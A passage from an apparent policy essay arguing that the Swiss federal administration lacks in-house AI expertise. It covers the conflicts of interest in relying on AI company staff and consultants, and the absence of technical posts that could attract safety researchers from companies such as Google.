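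Consulting AI company staff works for general questions about how models behave, but it works badly for questions about dependence on those companies. Google's staff, for example, can't give neutral advice on whether the government should buy from Google. Independent consultants only partly solve this problem. The Bundeskanzlei warns that a lack of skills inside the administration increases its dependence on outside consultants and the risk that it uses AI inefficiently or breaks the rules. In March 2026 the government was looking for outside suppliers of data and AI services worth 57 million francs, according to Swiss IT Magazine. The administration needs people who can judge the quality of those services.

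Hiring a researcher from an AI company avoids the conflict of interest, at least once the person has sold any shares in the old employer. But the government needs a post to offer, as Britain had when it recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. In 2026, a safety researcher who wanted to move from Google's Zurich office to the Swiss government would have found a coordination team of two and a half posts that gives no technical advice, and a data science centre that mainly helps other offices with their own AI projects.
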